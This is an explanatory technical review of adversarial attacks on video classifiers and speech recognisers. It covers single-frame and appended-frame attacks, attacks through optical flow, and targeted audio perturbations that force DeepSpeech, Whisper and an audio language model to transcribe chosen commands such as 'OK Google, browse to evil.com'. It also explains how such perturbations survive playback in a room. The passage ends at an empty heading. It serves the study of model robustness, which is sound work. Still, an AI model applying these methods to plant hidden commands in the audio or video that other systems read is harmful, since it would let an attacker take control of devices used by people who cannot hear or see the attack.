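Wei and colleagues concluded that LSTMs and GRUs are easier to attack than plain recurrent networks because they have longer memories. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A perturbation in early frames can alter the outputs at later, unchanged frames only if the model carries information forward.
2. An LSTM or GRU carries information further than a plain recurrent network. A model that simply averages the features of its frames (average pooling) carries none.
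3. The same early perturbation therefore alters more of the later outputs in an LSTM or GRU.
4. The label of the clip depends on these outputs, so a longer memory makes the model easier to fool.

Their evidence is a transfer experiment with four models, in which they usually changed the first 20 of 40 frames. The table gives fooling rates in per cent. Each column shows the model they used to compute the perturbations, and each row shows the model they tested them on.

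| Tested on | Computed on plain RNN | Computed on LSTM | Computed on GRU | Computed on average pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RNN | 95.2 | 84.1 | 81.8 | 84.1 |
| LSTM | 95.2 | 100 | 92.4 | 96.8 |
| GRU | 95.2 | 97.1 | 100 | 95.2 |
| Average pooling | 71.0 | 76.8 | 66.7 | 87.3 |

Perturbations computed on other models fooled the GRU in 95.8 per cent of cases on average, the LSTM in 94.8 per cent, the plain network in 83.3 per cent and the pooling model in 71.5 per cent. This order fits the argument, but the gaps are smaller in the white-box cases, where the perturbations were computed on the same model they were tested on. There, even the pooling model, which has no memory, was wrong 87.3 per cent of the time.

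That last figure makes the experiment a weak test of the first premise. With half the frames changed, half of the pooling model's average comes from perturbed features, so the attack does not need the perturbation to propagate to other frames. Comparing the four models with one changed frame would separate the effect of memory much better, but Wei and colleagues do not report that comparison.

The paper also reports no accuracy on clean clips for any of the models. If a model classifies many clips correctly but by a small margin, it is easy to make it change its label, whatever kind of memory it has. The LSTM and GRU might have differed from the plain network in these margins as well as in memory. All the results also come from one dataset.

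The number of test clips used for the table is also missing, and the percentages suggest that it was small. The percentages in each column match whole numbers of clips out of some total between 62 and 69. In the last column, for example, 53, 61, 60 and 55 clips out of 63 give exactly the published figures. If the samples were this small, the white-box gap between the plain network and the LSTM is a difference of three clips.

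The effect of a perturbation can also wear off. When Wei and colleagues changed only the first eight frames, the model returned to the correct label for the last four frames in one of their four illustrated clips. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) points out that feedback can also amplify a perturbation. The effect therefore depends on both how strongly the network's state reacts to the perturbation and how long the state retains it.

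Evidence from outside video is mixed. *Understanding the Functional Roles of Modelling Components in Spiking Neural Networks* (2024) found that recurrent connections made spiking networks, which pass signals as brief pulses, more vulnerable. It attributes this to the extra paths along which an error can spread. This supports the first premise but provides little evidence about how longer memory compares with shorter memory.

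*Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) gives a better test of the last step. Several recurrent models read images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time and classified each image from the state after all 784 steps, which required a long memory. On clean images, the antisymmetric RNN and the coupled oscillatory RNN had accuracies of 97.5 and 99.1 per cent. Under a gradient sign attack of strength 0.05, these fell to 24.7 and 85.5 per cent. The attack could change every pixel, so it did not test sparse perturbations, but the results show that models able to use inputs from equally far back can differ widely in robustness.

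*On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models* (2023), a small comparison, contradicts part of the ranking by Wei and colleagues, since the plain network appeared to be among the most vulnerable models, along with the GRU. But its single-step attack did more damage than its iterated attacks. Usually the reverse is true, which suggests that the iterated attacks were badly set up.

A failed attack doesn't show that a frame is safe, so *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) calculates guaranteed limits on a recurrent network's class scores. It encloses each curved function in the network between straight lines, or between planes where two gates multiply, and traces these back from the output to the input. This gives a lower and an upper bound on each class's score when the input changes by up to ε. If the correct class's lower bound is above every other class's upper bound, no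 attack within ε can succeed.

Ko and colleagues applied this method to LSTMs that read handwritten digits as sequences, allowing one frame to change at a time. The frames with the smallest limits may be the weakest, although loose bounds can also produce a small limit. The method is slow. With 16 graphics processors, 1,000 samples took a day, even though the LSTMs read only 14 frames, each much smaller than a video frame.

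### One frame in models without recurrence

If sparse attacks needed a memory to propagate their effect, they should fail on models without one. Hwang and colleagues attacked three convolutional models without recurrence: I3D, SlowFast and ir-CSN, a deeper network that splits up its filters to save computation. They took 4,000 clips from Kinetics-400, ten for each of its 400 actions, and applied the iterated gradient sign attack to one frame at a time, trying each of the 32 positions.

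In I3D and SlowFast, every fourth frame was much weaker than its neighbours. The weak frames in I3D were 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 31, and the causes are in its first two layers. The first layer's filters read the clip in five-frame windows. If the software pads the front of the clip with two blank frames, as is usual, these windows end at frames 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on. The next layer keeps only every second result, which leaves the windows ending at frames 3, 7, 11 and so on.

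The filters also give the five frames in a window unequal weights. The average sizes of these weights were 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, so the last frame gets almost 60 per cent of the total. In the window from frame 3 to frame 7, frames 4, 5 and 6 have weights of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and they appear in no other remaining window. Frame 7 has a weight of 0.10 and appears again in the next window with a weight of 0.01. The step of four frames is part of the design, but the uneven weights come from training, so another trained copy of I3D might have less pronounced weak points.

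SlowFast has weak frames for a different reason. Its slow pathway reads only every fourth frame from 1 to 29, and these are exactly the eight weak frames. A perturbation to one of these frames enters both pathways, while a perturbation to any other frame enters only the fast one.

ir-CSN, whose early layers skip no frames, showed no such pattern. It was still vulnerable, with a fooling rate of 75.4 per cent at ε = 16 even when the attack changed its most resistant frame. The rate was higher near both ends of the clip, which Hwang and colleagues attributed to the blank padding there.

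Adding random noise of up to 64 levels to one frame was enough to identify the weakest frame positions, using as few as 100 clips. Noise contains no information about the gradient, so the weakness comes from the frame's position rather than from a particular perturbation. A perturbation computed for one weak frame also worked well in another weak frame. The attacker still needs the altered frame to end up in a weak position, and a defence can prevent this by shuffling the frames.

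In the final attack, Hwang and colleagues changed only each model's weakest frame (frame 31 for I3D, 29 for SlowFast and 1 for ir-CSN). The last column gives their results using Wei and colleagues' method on the same models.

| Model | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | Earlier sparse attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 83% | 95% | 99% | 100% | 81% |
| SlowFast | 73% | 90% | 96% | 98% | 72% |
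| ir-CSN | 60% | 79% | 91% | 97% | 68% |

A one-frame attack can therefore succeed without recurrence. A perturbation in one frame can spread through filters that span several frames, and when the model combines all the steps into one label. Hwang and colleagues attribute the earlier method's lower rates, in the last column, to its reliance on propagation through an LSTM. But their comparison omits the size of the earlier method's perturbations, so it does not show which method works better at equal perturbation size. The earlier method also fooled all three models in more than two thirds of cases, which is hard to reconcile with its depending on an LSTM.

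Fifteen people then watched pairs of clips, an original and an attacked version for three seconds each, and said whether they noticed a difference. The attacked clips were made from four videos, using four perturbation strengths up to ε = 16 and three target models. Viewers reported a difference less often for these pairs than for pairs of identical clips, so they were effectively guessing. They easily noticed the stronger perturbations when shown the altered frame as a still picture for two seconds, so pausing the video on that frame can reveal the attack.

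Hwang and colleagues also computed universal perturbations for one frame. When these were computed from 1,500 videos with ε = 32, the fooling rate on 1,000 new clips was above 80 per cent for all three models. Computing the perturbation over several weak frames raised the rate above 90 per cent for I3D and SlowFast, with only 500 or 1,000 videos. But these perturbations are at least twice as strong as the strongest in the viewer study, so that study gives no evidence that people would miss them.

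Video language models that sample few frames can miss what happens between them. *Dense Video Understanding with Gated Residual Tokenization* (2025) lists limits of 8, 20 and 32 frames per clip, and *Caved or Convinced* (2026) shows that evenly spaced sampling can skip any event shorter than the gap between two sampled frames.

### Frames appended to the clip

An attacker can also leave the original frames alone and add new ones. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack*, added dummy frames with text such as "thanks for watching" to the end of a clip and perturbed only those frames. In one example, the model still labelled a clip "bench press" when the added frames were clean, but labelled it "surfing" when they were perturbed.

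This attack fits only a loose definition of an adversarial example, because viewers can see the added frames. It relies on those frames looking like an ordinary closing title. However, the attacker needs less access, because some systems may let people add to a video without letting them edit it.

Chen and colleagues tested six models, including a CNN with an LSTM, on clips that each model had labelled correctly. On UCF101 the fooling rate was between 95.1 and 100 per cent, about the same as when they perturbed the original frames. The mean perturbation was 0.02 to 0.14, compared with 0.20 to 0.25 for the original frames. These perturbation figures exclude the dummy frames themselves, which differ from the rest of the video by far more than the size of the perturbation. They argue that a shared ending makes all clips more alike and so moves them closer to the boundary between classes. They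 give no fooling rate for clean endings, so it is unclear how often the closing title alone would fool the models.

An attack on the last frames made the model with the LSTM wrong every time, with a mean perturbation of only 0.02. No original frames follow these, so the attack cannot rely on the perturbation propagating into later ones. This fits the ten-frame example, where the last frame matters most if only the final output counts and the memory fades. Perturbing early frames and relying on a long memory is therefore only one way to fool a recurrent model.

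Dummy frames helped most with universal perturbations, though not for every model and dataset. For P3D, a convolutional model, perturbing dummy frames instead of original ones raised the fooling rate on UCF101 from 20.7 to 98.4 per cent. For the LSTM, it raised the rate from 18.1 to 47.1 per cent on UCF101 but lowered it from 69.6 to 45.7 per cent on a second dataset, HMDB51. Chen and colleagues also computed perturbations on five of the six models and tested them on the sixth. Perturbed dummy frames fooled the sixth model in 2.0 to 77.6 per cent of cases, depending on which model was left out, compared with 0 to 35.7 per cent for perturbed original frames.

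Perturbed endings worked less well for targeted attacks, which try to make the model output a particular label. In one version, using I3D, they produced the chosen label in 27.4 per cent of cases, compared with 84.6 per cent for perturbed original frames. Chen and colleagues suggest that the ending pushes every clip in a similar direction, which helps untargeted attacks but can hinder targeted ones. The simplest countermeasure is to cut off the end of the clip.

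### Attacks through the optical flow

In a two-stream model, the motion stream receives optical flow computed from the frames, rather than the frames themselves. An attacker who wants to change the frames must therefore work out how each pixel affects the flow and how the flow affects the label. Traditional programs for computing optical flow do not provide a usable gradient of the flow with respect to the pixels.

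Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers*, replaced the traditional program with FlowNet2, a neural network that estimates optical flow. The whole path from frames to label then has a gradient. If vₙ is the flow between frames xₙ and xₙ₊₁, the chain rule gives, for a frame with neighbours on both sides,

∂J/∂xₙ = (∂J/∂vₙ₋₁)(∂vₙ₋₁/∂xₙ) + (∂J/∂vₙ)(∂vₙ/∂xₙ).

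Each inner frame has two terms because it helps determine the flow on either side of it, while the first and last frames have only one term each. The model computed 10 flow fields from 11 frames, so changing one inner frame could affect two of the fields. Changing every second frame, starting with the second, could affect all 10. A sparse perturbation can therefore affect a larger share of the flow fields than of the frames.

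To choose the frames, Inkawhich and colleagues averaged the absolute gradient over each frame and began with the frame that had the highest average. They changed it by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, checked the label, and went on to the next frame if the label was still correct. One version used the original gradient throughout, and another recalculated it after every unsuccessful change.

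At ε = 0.005, which is about 1.3 levels out of 255 if the pixel values run from 0 to 1, the effects on accuracy on UCF101 were very different:

| Attack | Accuracy (per cent) | Frames changed per success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | – |
| All frames at once | 25.7 | 11 |
| Frame by frame, original gradient | 25.3 | 2.4 |
| Frame by frame, new gradient each time | 3.8 | 2.9 |

Changing about three frames with recalculated gradients was more effective than changing all 11 with a single gradient. A frame-by-frame attack that kept the original gradient did hardly better than the attack on all frames, so most of the advantage comes from the recalculation. Part of it could also come from having several chances and stopping at the first success, which both frame-by-frame versions did. Across all attack strengths tested, more than 40 per cent of the successes with recalculated gradients needed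 only one changed frame.

On one clip of rowing, at ε = 0.025, the attack on all frames changed the label to "breaststroke". The version with the original gradient produced the same label by changing three frames, and the version with fresh gradients produced "front crawl" by changing two.

These results are for the motion stream alone. Inkawhich and colleagues argue that fooling this stream compromises the whole model, because in earlier work it was more accurate than the colour stream (83.7 per cent against 73.0 per cent). That is plausible but untested. A colour stream that is still confident of the correct label could outweigh the motion stream when the model combines their predictions.

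The perturbations' effect also depended on the flow program. They did little at low strength against models that used the traditional programs TV-L1 and Farnebäck, but still reduced accuracy considerably at high strength. At ε = 0.035, the advantage of fresh gradients over the attack on all frames was nearly 13 percentage points with FlowNet2, but about 6 with TV-L1 and about 3 with Farnebäck.

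## Making a speech recogniser write a chosen sentence

A video model picks its answer from a fixed list of labels, so an attacker who wants a particular label only has to make it the most probable. A speech recogniser builds its output from symbols instead of choosing from a list of sentences. DeepSpeech computes probabilities for 28 symbols in each frame, and a decoding step turns them into text. At 50 frames per second, one second of sound allows 28⁵⁰, or about 10⁷², symbol sequences. To force a sentence, the attacker has to change the most probable symbol in many frames at once, and a single wrong letter means the output doesn't match the chosen sentence. *TransferBreaker* (2026), which tests only untargeted attacks, describes the need for a specific and often lengthy output as an additional constraint.

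The attacker also doesn't know which frame should produce which letter. The word "light" can come early or late in the recording, quickly or slowly, and the attack would still succeed. CTC, the loss used to train DeepSpeech, allows for all of these timings.

### How CTC scores a text

An alignment assigns one symbol to each frame, and the symbol may be a blank, written "–" here. Merging neighbouring copies of the same symbol and then deleting the blanks turns an alignment into text, so "aab––b" becomes "abb". The blanks between the two b's keep them from merging, so a word with a double letter, such as "hello", needs at least one more frame than it has letters.

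The probability of an alignment is the product of its symbols' probabilities, and the probability of a text is the sum over all alignments that reduce to it:

Pr(p) = Σ y₁(π₁) · y₂(π₂) · … · y_T(π_T), CTC loss = −log Pr(p).

Here p is the text, π runs over its alignments, and yᵢ(πᵢ) is the probability in frame i of the symbol that π assigns to that frame.

Take two frames, each with probabilities of 0.3 for a, 0.1 for b and 0.6 for the blank. They can produce five texts:

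| Text | Alignments | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "a" | aa, a–, –a | 0.09 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.45 |
| (empty) | –– | 0.36 |
| "b" | bb, b–, –b | 0.01 + 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.13 |
| "ab" | ab | 0.03 |
| "ba" | ba | 0.03 |

The most probable text is "a", but greedy decoding returns the empty text. It takes the most probable symbol in each frame, which gives two blanks, and reduces only that alignment. Beam search decoding follows several alignments at once and adds up the probabilities of those that give the same text, so here it returns "a".

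An attacker who wants the output "a" would not need to change anything if the recogniser used beam search, which already outputs "a". With greedy decoding, the attacker has to make "a" more probable than the blank in at least one frame. If the attacker shifts the first frame's probabilities to 0.46 for "a" and 0.44 for the blank, the best alignment becomes "a–", which decodes to "a".

With 50 frames, the word "light" has about 29 billion alignments. Software avoids listing them by going through the frames in order and keeping one running total for each position in the text. This makes the loss and its gradient quick to compute, so an attacker can use CTC without choosing an alignment first.

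### Houdini and similar-sounding phrases

An early attack on this kind of recogniser started from a different loss. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, attacked a network with two convolutional layers and seven bidirectional LSTM layers, trained with CTC. They wanted to change the word error rate itself, but that rate moves in jumps and has no useful gradient. Their replacement is

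Pr(γ > g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ)) · WER(ŷ, y),

where ŷ is the model's current output, y the correct text, g the score the model gives to a text, and γ a random number from the standard normal distribution. When the model strongly prefers a wrong output, the first factor approaches 1 and the product approaches the word error rate. For a targeted attack, y is the sentence the attacker wants.

This worked well without a target. At the smallest perturbation limit, the word error rate was 2.3 times as high as with the CTC loss. In targeted attacks, the model's output came closer to the target when the target sounded similar to the original sentence. When the two sounded very different, the output was wrong but did not necessarily resemble the target. In one example, the speaker said "a great saint saint Francis Xavier", the target was "a green thank saint frenzier", and the model wrote "a green thanked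 saint fredstus savia". The word error rate against the target was 60 per cent. The paper gives examples of targeted attacks but no success rate.

One possible cause is a factor of exp(−d²/2) in the gradient, where d is the difference between the two scores. When d is 5, the factor is about 0.000004, so a distant target produces almost no gradient. This would stall an attack that uses the gradient's size, but not one that uses only its direction. Cisse and colleagues concluded that targeted attacks seemed much harder on speech models than on the vision models they tested.

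### The CTC attack on DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner showed the next year that the target sentence need not sound anything like the original audio. They backpropagated through the unrolled LSTM and the feature computation to each audio sample. They optimised the whole clip together, whereas earlier work on hidden voice commands built its sound one frame at a time. Optimising the whole clip matters because neighbouring frames share samples and the LSTM carries its state forward, so a change that helps one letter can damage another.

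Their first attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · CTC(x + δ, t) subject to dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ,

where ‖δ‖₂² is the sum of the squared changes and τ is a limit on loudness in relative decibels. Minimising the loudness directly works badly. It depends only on the loudest sample, so as soon as the optimiser has reduced that sample, another becomes the loudest, and the search tends to oscillate. Carlini and Wagner therefore lower the limit in stages:

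1. They set τ high enough for the target to be within reach.
2. They update all samples of δ together with Adam, an optimisation method that adapts the step size for each number.
3. Once the decoded text matches the target exactly, they reduce τ and continue from the perturbation they have.
4. They stop when they can no longer find a solution, after at most 5,000 iterations.

The CTC loss is stricter than this search needs. A loss of zero guarantees the target text, but the text usually appears while the loss is much higher. In one plotted example, the transcript was correct once the loss fell below 10. With natural logarithms, a loss of 10 means a probability of about 0.005 per cent for the target sentence, which is enough if every other sentence is even less likely. The loss can still be reduced after the transcript is correct. It can also be reduced without fixing the character that is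 wrong. If the target is "ABCD" and the model already writes "ABCX", making the A more certain lowers the loss, although only the X has to change.

### A fixed alignment and a margin loss

Their second attack removes this wasted effort with a margin loss. For a frame with probabilities y and a target symbol t, it is

ℓ(y, t) = max(max over s ≠ t of y(s) − y(t), 0).

The loss measures how far the highest score among the other symbols is above the target symbol's score, and is zero once the target scores highest. The paper's formula reverses this subtraction, which contradicts its explanation that there is nothing more to gain from optimising once the target symbol is ahead.

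In the two-frame example, suppose the desired alignment is "a–". The loss is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 in the first frame and zero in the second, where the blank already scores highest. The optimiser changes only the first frame and stops once "a" scores higher than the blank, whereas with the CTC loss it would keep changing both frames.

The margin loss needs a target symbol for every frame, so the attacker has to choose an alignment, and there are too many to try them all. Carlini and Wagner take a successful example from the first attack and use the highest-scoring symbol in each frame as that frame's target. They keep this alignment fixed and continue optimising the same perturbation with the margin loss.

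They also noticed that some characters are harder to produce than others. A single constant c has to be large enough for the hardest character, which makes it larger than necessary for the rest. The second attack gives each position in the alignment its own weight:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + Σ cᵢ · ℓ(yᵢ, πᵢ) subject to dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ.

### What the attack achieved

The test used the first 100 clips from the test set of Common Voice, a public collection of recorded sentences. For each clip, Carlini and Wagner chose ten incorrect transcripts at random, excluding any too long for the clip. The first attack produced all ten targets exactly for every clip. The table also gives their results for harder and easier tasks, with decibel values converted to peak amplitude.

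| Task | Mean perturbation | Peak, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen sentence, CTC loss | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| Chosen sentence, margin loss, greedy decoding only | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| 50 characters per second | −18 dB | 12.6% |
| Chosen sentence from classical music | −20 dB | 10% |
| Silence | below −45 dB | below 0.6% |

The 100 per cent success rate is weak evidence that the task is easy, because the attack could start with a loud perturbation and reduce it only after succeeding. Loudness is a better measure of difficulty. The margin loss more than halved the peak amplitude, but it made the attack dependent on the decoder. Under beam search, the output was often closer to the target than to the original but did not match the target. As the two-frame example shows, this happens because the margin loss targets one alignment, while beam search adds up the probabilities of many.

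DeepSpeech can output at most fifty characters per second, because it produces at most one per frame. This is far faster than anyone speaks. At this rate, only one alignment is possible, so an attacker can apply the margin loss directly. The perturbation is much louder, though, because no frame can be left blank or repeat the letter of a neighbouring frame.

The music clips lasted five seconds and contained no speech. The attack needed up to 20,000 iterations on them, four times the earlier limit. Silence was the easiest target. Carlini and Wagner defined it as any sequence of blanks and spaces, so the attack did not have to produce any particular letter.

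Each extra character in the target required about 0.1 dB more distortion, but longer original recordings were easier to attack, partly because speech is easy to silence. The attacker can suppress some of the sounds in a long recording and keep those that fit the target, whereas a short recording forces the attacker to create more of the letters. The effects of target length and recording length roughly cancelled out, although there were too few data to establish this statistically.

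Making one example took about an hour on a single graphics card of the time. Making ten at once cut this to a few minutes each, followed by some individual adjustment.

### Why one gradient step fails

The gradient sign step, which is often enough to change an image label, did not produce a chosen sentence. Carlini and Wagner compared the CTC loss along two straight lines from the same recording, one in the gradient sign direction and one towards a known adversarial example. The loss fell faster at first in the gradient sign direction but soon levelled off. It fell more slowly along the other line, which eventually reached the target.

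They attribute this to the feature computation and the many LSTM steps, which make the output so non-linear that the starting gradient doesn't show how to reach a target this far away. This limits the near-linear explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues gave for adversarial images. A single gradient step can still cause an untargeted error, since almost any change to the text counts as one.

Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, found the same difference on two recognisers. Whether the attack took one gradient sign step or seven smaller ones, the word error rate against the target sentence stayed close to 100 per cent, even at strengths that destroyed the original transcript. They expected more iterations to bring the output closer to the target.

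### Why slight noise undoes the attack

Because the first attack keeps lowering its loudness limit, the recording ends up only just on the target's side of the boundary. In the two-frame example, "a" scores 0.46 and the blank 0.44, so a disturbance that moves 0.02 from "a" to the blank brings back the empty text. Carlini and Wagner found that adding random noise to each sample removed the target text, even when the noise was too weak to affect the transcripts of ordinary recordings.

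An attacker can make an adversarial example more robust by making the perturbation louder. Carlini and Wagner optimised over many noisy copies of the recording to make an example that survived noise at −30 dB. This made the perturbation about 10 dB louder, or roughly three times the amplitude. For an example that survived MP3 compression, the increase was about 15 dB, or almost six times the amplitude. Compression has no usable gradient, so they computed the gradient as if compression left the sound unchanged. Each step was probably somewhat wrong, but the errors averaged out over many steps. None of their examples survived playback through a loudspeaker.

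### Recognisers with attention decoders

An encoder-decoder model such as Whisper writes token by token instead of assigning a letter to each frame. For a target of L tokens, the usual loss is

J = −Σ log Pr(tₗ | t₁, …, tₗ₋₁, x), with l from 1 to L.

The attacker no longer needs to sum over alignments, because attention determines which parts of the sound affect each token. But a wrong token becomes part of the input for all later ones, so errors can spread through the text as well as the sound.

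In *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition*, Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas and colleagues (2020) tried to exploit this in an untargeted attack. Their model has a shared LSTM encoder with both a CTC output and an attention decoder. An earlier attack had summed the loss over the whole sentence before taking a gradient sign step, and the researchers suspected that this could dilute a disturbance that works well at one point.

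Their static window uses the loss from only a few consecutive tokens. For a synthetic recording of "Anie gave Christina a present and it was beautiful", they used three tokens starting from the fourth. The model then wrote "any game christian out priasant and it was beautiful", which has five errors in nine words, although "any" was there before the attack. The second half of the sentence was unaffected, so the disturbance did not spread far.

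The moving window applies the same idea along the whole sentence. It advances by a fixed number of tokens and computes a gradient gₖ at each position k. Each gradient is divided by the sum of its absolute values, so that no single position dominates, and the attack uses the sign of the total:

δ = ε · sign(Σ gₖ / ‖gₖ‖₁).

On a recording of the Peter Piper tongue-twister, this produced a character error rate of 54.3 per cent, compared with 41.3 per cent for a gradient from the CTC output. An equal mixture of the two perturbations gave a lower rate than either, 34.8 per cent. On a test set of recorded talks, the moving window raised the word error rate of a normally trained model from 22.8 to 89.1 per cent when only the attention decoder was used. When the CTC output had half the weight in decoding, the rate rose from 18.6 to 89.9 per cent, so combining the two types of output gave no protection.

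These attacks change the words without controlling what replaces them. Kürzinger and colleagues also altered the log-mel features directly and did not build a waveform from them, so the results don't show how the attack would sound. They used the examples mainly to train a more robust model.

Żelasko and colleagues tested target phrases on both types of model, using an attack that also hides its noise under louder sounds. On 100 pairs of recordings and target phrases of similar length, the word error rate against the target was 5.1 per cent for DeepSpeech 2, which uses CTC, and 4.0 per cent for a transformer with an attention decoder. The attack therefore controlled the transformer as well as it controlled DeepSpeech 2, but it probably needed more noise to do so. The initial limit on the change to each sample was 0.01 for DeepSpeech 2 and 0.75 for the transformer, and the researchers describe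 the magnitude of the transformer attack as high.

### Forcing a sentence on Whisper

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, adapted the method to Whisper soon after its release. They kept the shrinking limit and replaced the CTC loss with the loss over tokens. The attack did not work well at first, and they traced this to the first token, which was particularly hard to change. Giving that token twice the weight of the others made the attack work well.

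The target sentence was always "OK Google, browse to evil.com". The attack was tested on 17 clips for each version of Whisper, and only transcripts that matched the target exactly counted as successes. Whisper decoded with beam search, which Carlini and Wagner's margin loss had failed against.

| Whisper size | English-only: success | English-only: signal-to-noise | Multilingual: success | Multilingual: signal-to-noise |
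|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 94.1% | 41.3 dB | 82.3% | 36.6 dB |
| Base | 100% | 38.7 dB | 76.5% | 35.1 dB |
| Small | 82.4% | 40.0 dB | 52.9% | 32.0 dB |
| Medium | 76.5% | 40.5 dB | 64.7% | 29.5 dB |
| Large | – | – | 82.4% | 26.6 dB |

The multilingual versions were harder to control than the English-only ones of the same size, and the larger ones needed louder perturbations. However, the test used 17 clips, so each clip changes the success rate by almost 6 percentage points. The lowest rate, 52.9 per cent, represents nine clips, and the 82.4 per cent represents fourteen. Olivier and Raj also write that they required a signal-to-noise ratio above 30 dB for a success, but this cannot be true of every success if the averages for the medium and large multilingual models are below 30 dB.

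The attack took about 25 minutes per clip for the medium model, on a much faster graphics card than Carlini and Wagner had. A transformer trained on far less data than Whisper produced the target sentence every time at 37 dB. Whisper's training made it much better than this transformer at handling random noise, but only somewhat harder to control.

### Targeted attacks from 2025 and 2026

White-box attackers can still make open models write an exact phrase, though recent tests cover few models and mostly short phrases. The clearest result is for Qwen2-Audio, a language model that receives sound through the encoder of Whisper large-v3. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, computed one universal perturbation for each of three phrases. They needed gradients only from the encoder, not from the language model that writes the text.

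The attacker starts with a synthetic recording of the target phrase, which the encoder turns into a series of vectors, one per encoder frame. The attacker looks for a perturbation that can be added to many different recordings to make their encoder vectors point in the same directions as those of the target. Because the synthetic recording sets the timing of the phrase, the attacker doesn't have to search for an alignment.

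They tested each perturbation on 1,000 recordings from each of three collections not used to compute it. The transcript matched "Unlock the door" exactly in 92.6 per cent of cases on average, and "I will delete your data" in 91.5 per cent. The rate for "Hey Qwen" was 72.8 per cent, counting spellings such as "quinn". Random noise of the same strength never produced any of the phrases.

Ziv and colleagues limited the change to 0.02 per sample and describe this as perceptually subtle. If the speech reaches full volume, the limit corresponds to −34 dB, close to the average for Carlini and Wagner's first attack. But in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026), Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan found that random noise within the same limit reduced a standard computed estimate of speech quality from 4.64 to 1.63. Listeners would probably notice a change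 this large, even if they still understood the speech.

In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) attacked the speech translation models Seamless and Canary, which also write their output token by token. The targets were five short sentences, including "Shame on you" and "You make me sick". They judged success by meaning, with thresholds based on paraphrases of each target, so "you should be ashamed of yourself" could count as "shame on you".

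They had the model translate the target sentence through several languages and back, then used the most common wording as the new target, which turned "Are you insane?" into "Are you crazy?". This made the attack more effective, but it means the results show control over the message rather than the exact words. Liu and colleagues argue that existing attacks on speech recognisers do not work on models that predict one token at a time, but Olivier and Raj's experience with Whisper suggests that a modest change to the loss can be enough to make them work.

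Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, showed that the CTC attack still works on wav2vec 2.0, a transformer-based recogniser from 2020. His program tightened its limit on audible noise only after the model had transcribed the target sentence exactly in all of more than 700 simulated rooms. With a real loudspeaker and microphone, the model produced the exact sentence in at most four out of ten playbacks. With the best setting, the perturbation took 11.5 hours to compute and was still audible as noise.

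None of these targeted tests included a streaming transducer or Cohere Labs Transcribe, the most accurate model on the leaderboard of March 2026. Among other recent work, *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) leaves measuring how effective a white-box attack on Whisper could be to future work, and Prescott and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks. With the change to each sample limited to 0.001, these attacks raised the word error rate from 5.25 to 38.46 per cent for the base version of Whisper and from 3.94 to 10.06 per cent for wav2vec 2.0.

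## Staying unnoticed and surviving playback in a room

Carlini and Wagner fed their altered recordings directly into DeepSpeech, and none of the recordings worked when played through a loudspeaker. An attacker targeting a device in a room needs a perturbation that still works after passing through loudspeaker, air and microphone, and that people in the room don't notice. These aims conflict because a louder perturbation survives playback better but is easier to hear. Attackers on video models face the same conflict if they cannot edit the file and have to change what the camera sees, for example with a lamp.

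### What a room does to a sound

A microphone first picks up the sound that comes directly from the loudspeaker, then weaker copies reflected off the walls, ceiling and furniture. The impulse response of a room, h, is what the microphone records when the loudspeaker plays a single very short click. A digital recording x is a series of samples, and the room responds to each one as it would to a click of that strength. The microphone therefore receives the sum of many overlapping responses:

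z(n) = h(0) · x(n) + h(1) · x(n − 1) + h(2) · x(n − 2) + …

This operation is called convolution and written h ∗ x. If the direct sound arrives at full strength and one echo follows two samples later at half strength, the samples 4, −4, 0, 0 arrive as 4, −4, 2, −2.

Echoes also change the balance between frequencies. If an echo at half strength arrives 1 millisecond after the direct sound, a 1,000 Hz tone has completed one full cycle, so the echo adds to the direct sound and makes the tone 1.5 times as strong. A 500 Hz tone has completed only half a cycle, so the echo partly cancels the direct sound and halves the tone's strength. This changes the ratio between the two tones by a factor of three, and moving the microphone changes it again. In an ordinary room, echoes also last much longer than a 25-millisecond audio frame, so they carry part of the perturbation in one frame into later ones.

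The loudspeaker and microphone add noise of their own and weaken very low and very high frequencies.

### Computing one perturbation for many rooms

An attacker who knew the exact impulse response could include it in the optimisation, but the result might fail as soon as somebody moved the microphone. The usual solution is expectation over transformations, which Athalye and colleagues introduced for pictures that had to work after being printed and photographed. The attacker minimises the average loss over many possible distortions instead of the loss for the clean file:

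minimise E[J(h ∗ (x + δ), t)] subject to a limit on δ,

where E is the average over impulse responses h and t is the target text. At each step, the software draws one or more rooms at random, computes the gradient through the convolution and updates δ. This adds little difficulty, because convolution consists only of multiplication and addition.

The two tones show why averaging helps. In a second room, where the echo arrives after 0.5 milliseconds, the 1,000 Hz tone falls to half its strength and the 500 Hz tone rises to about 1.1 times. A perturbation placed entirely at 1,000 Hz has a strength of 1.5 in the first room and 0.5 in the second. If the attacker divides it equally between the two frequencies, the strengths are 1.0 and 0.8. If both frequencies influence the recogniser equally, and it outputs the target when their total strength is at least 0.75, only the divided perturbation works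 in both rooms. The divided perturbation also has the lower average loss, because the loss is high where an attack fails and can hardly fall further where it already succeeds.

### Commands hidden in music

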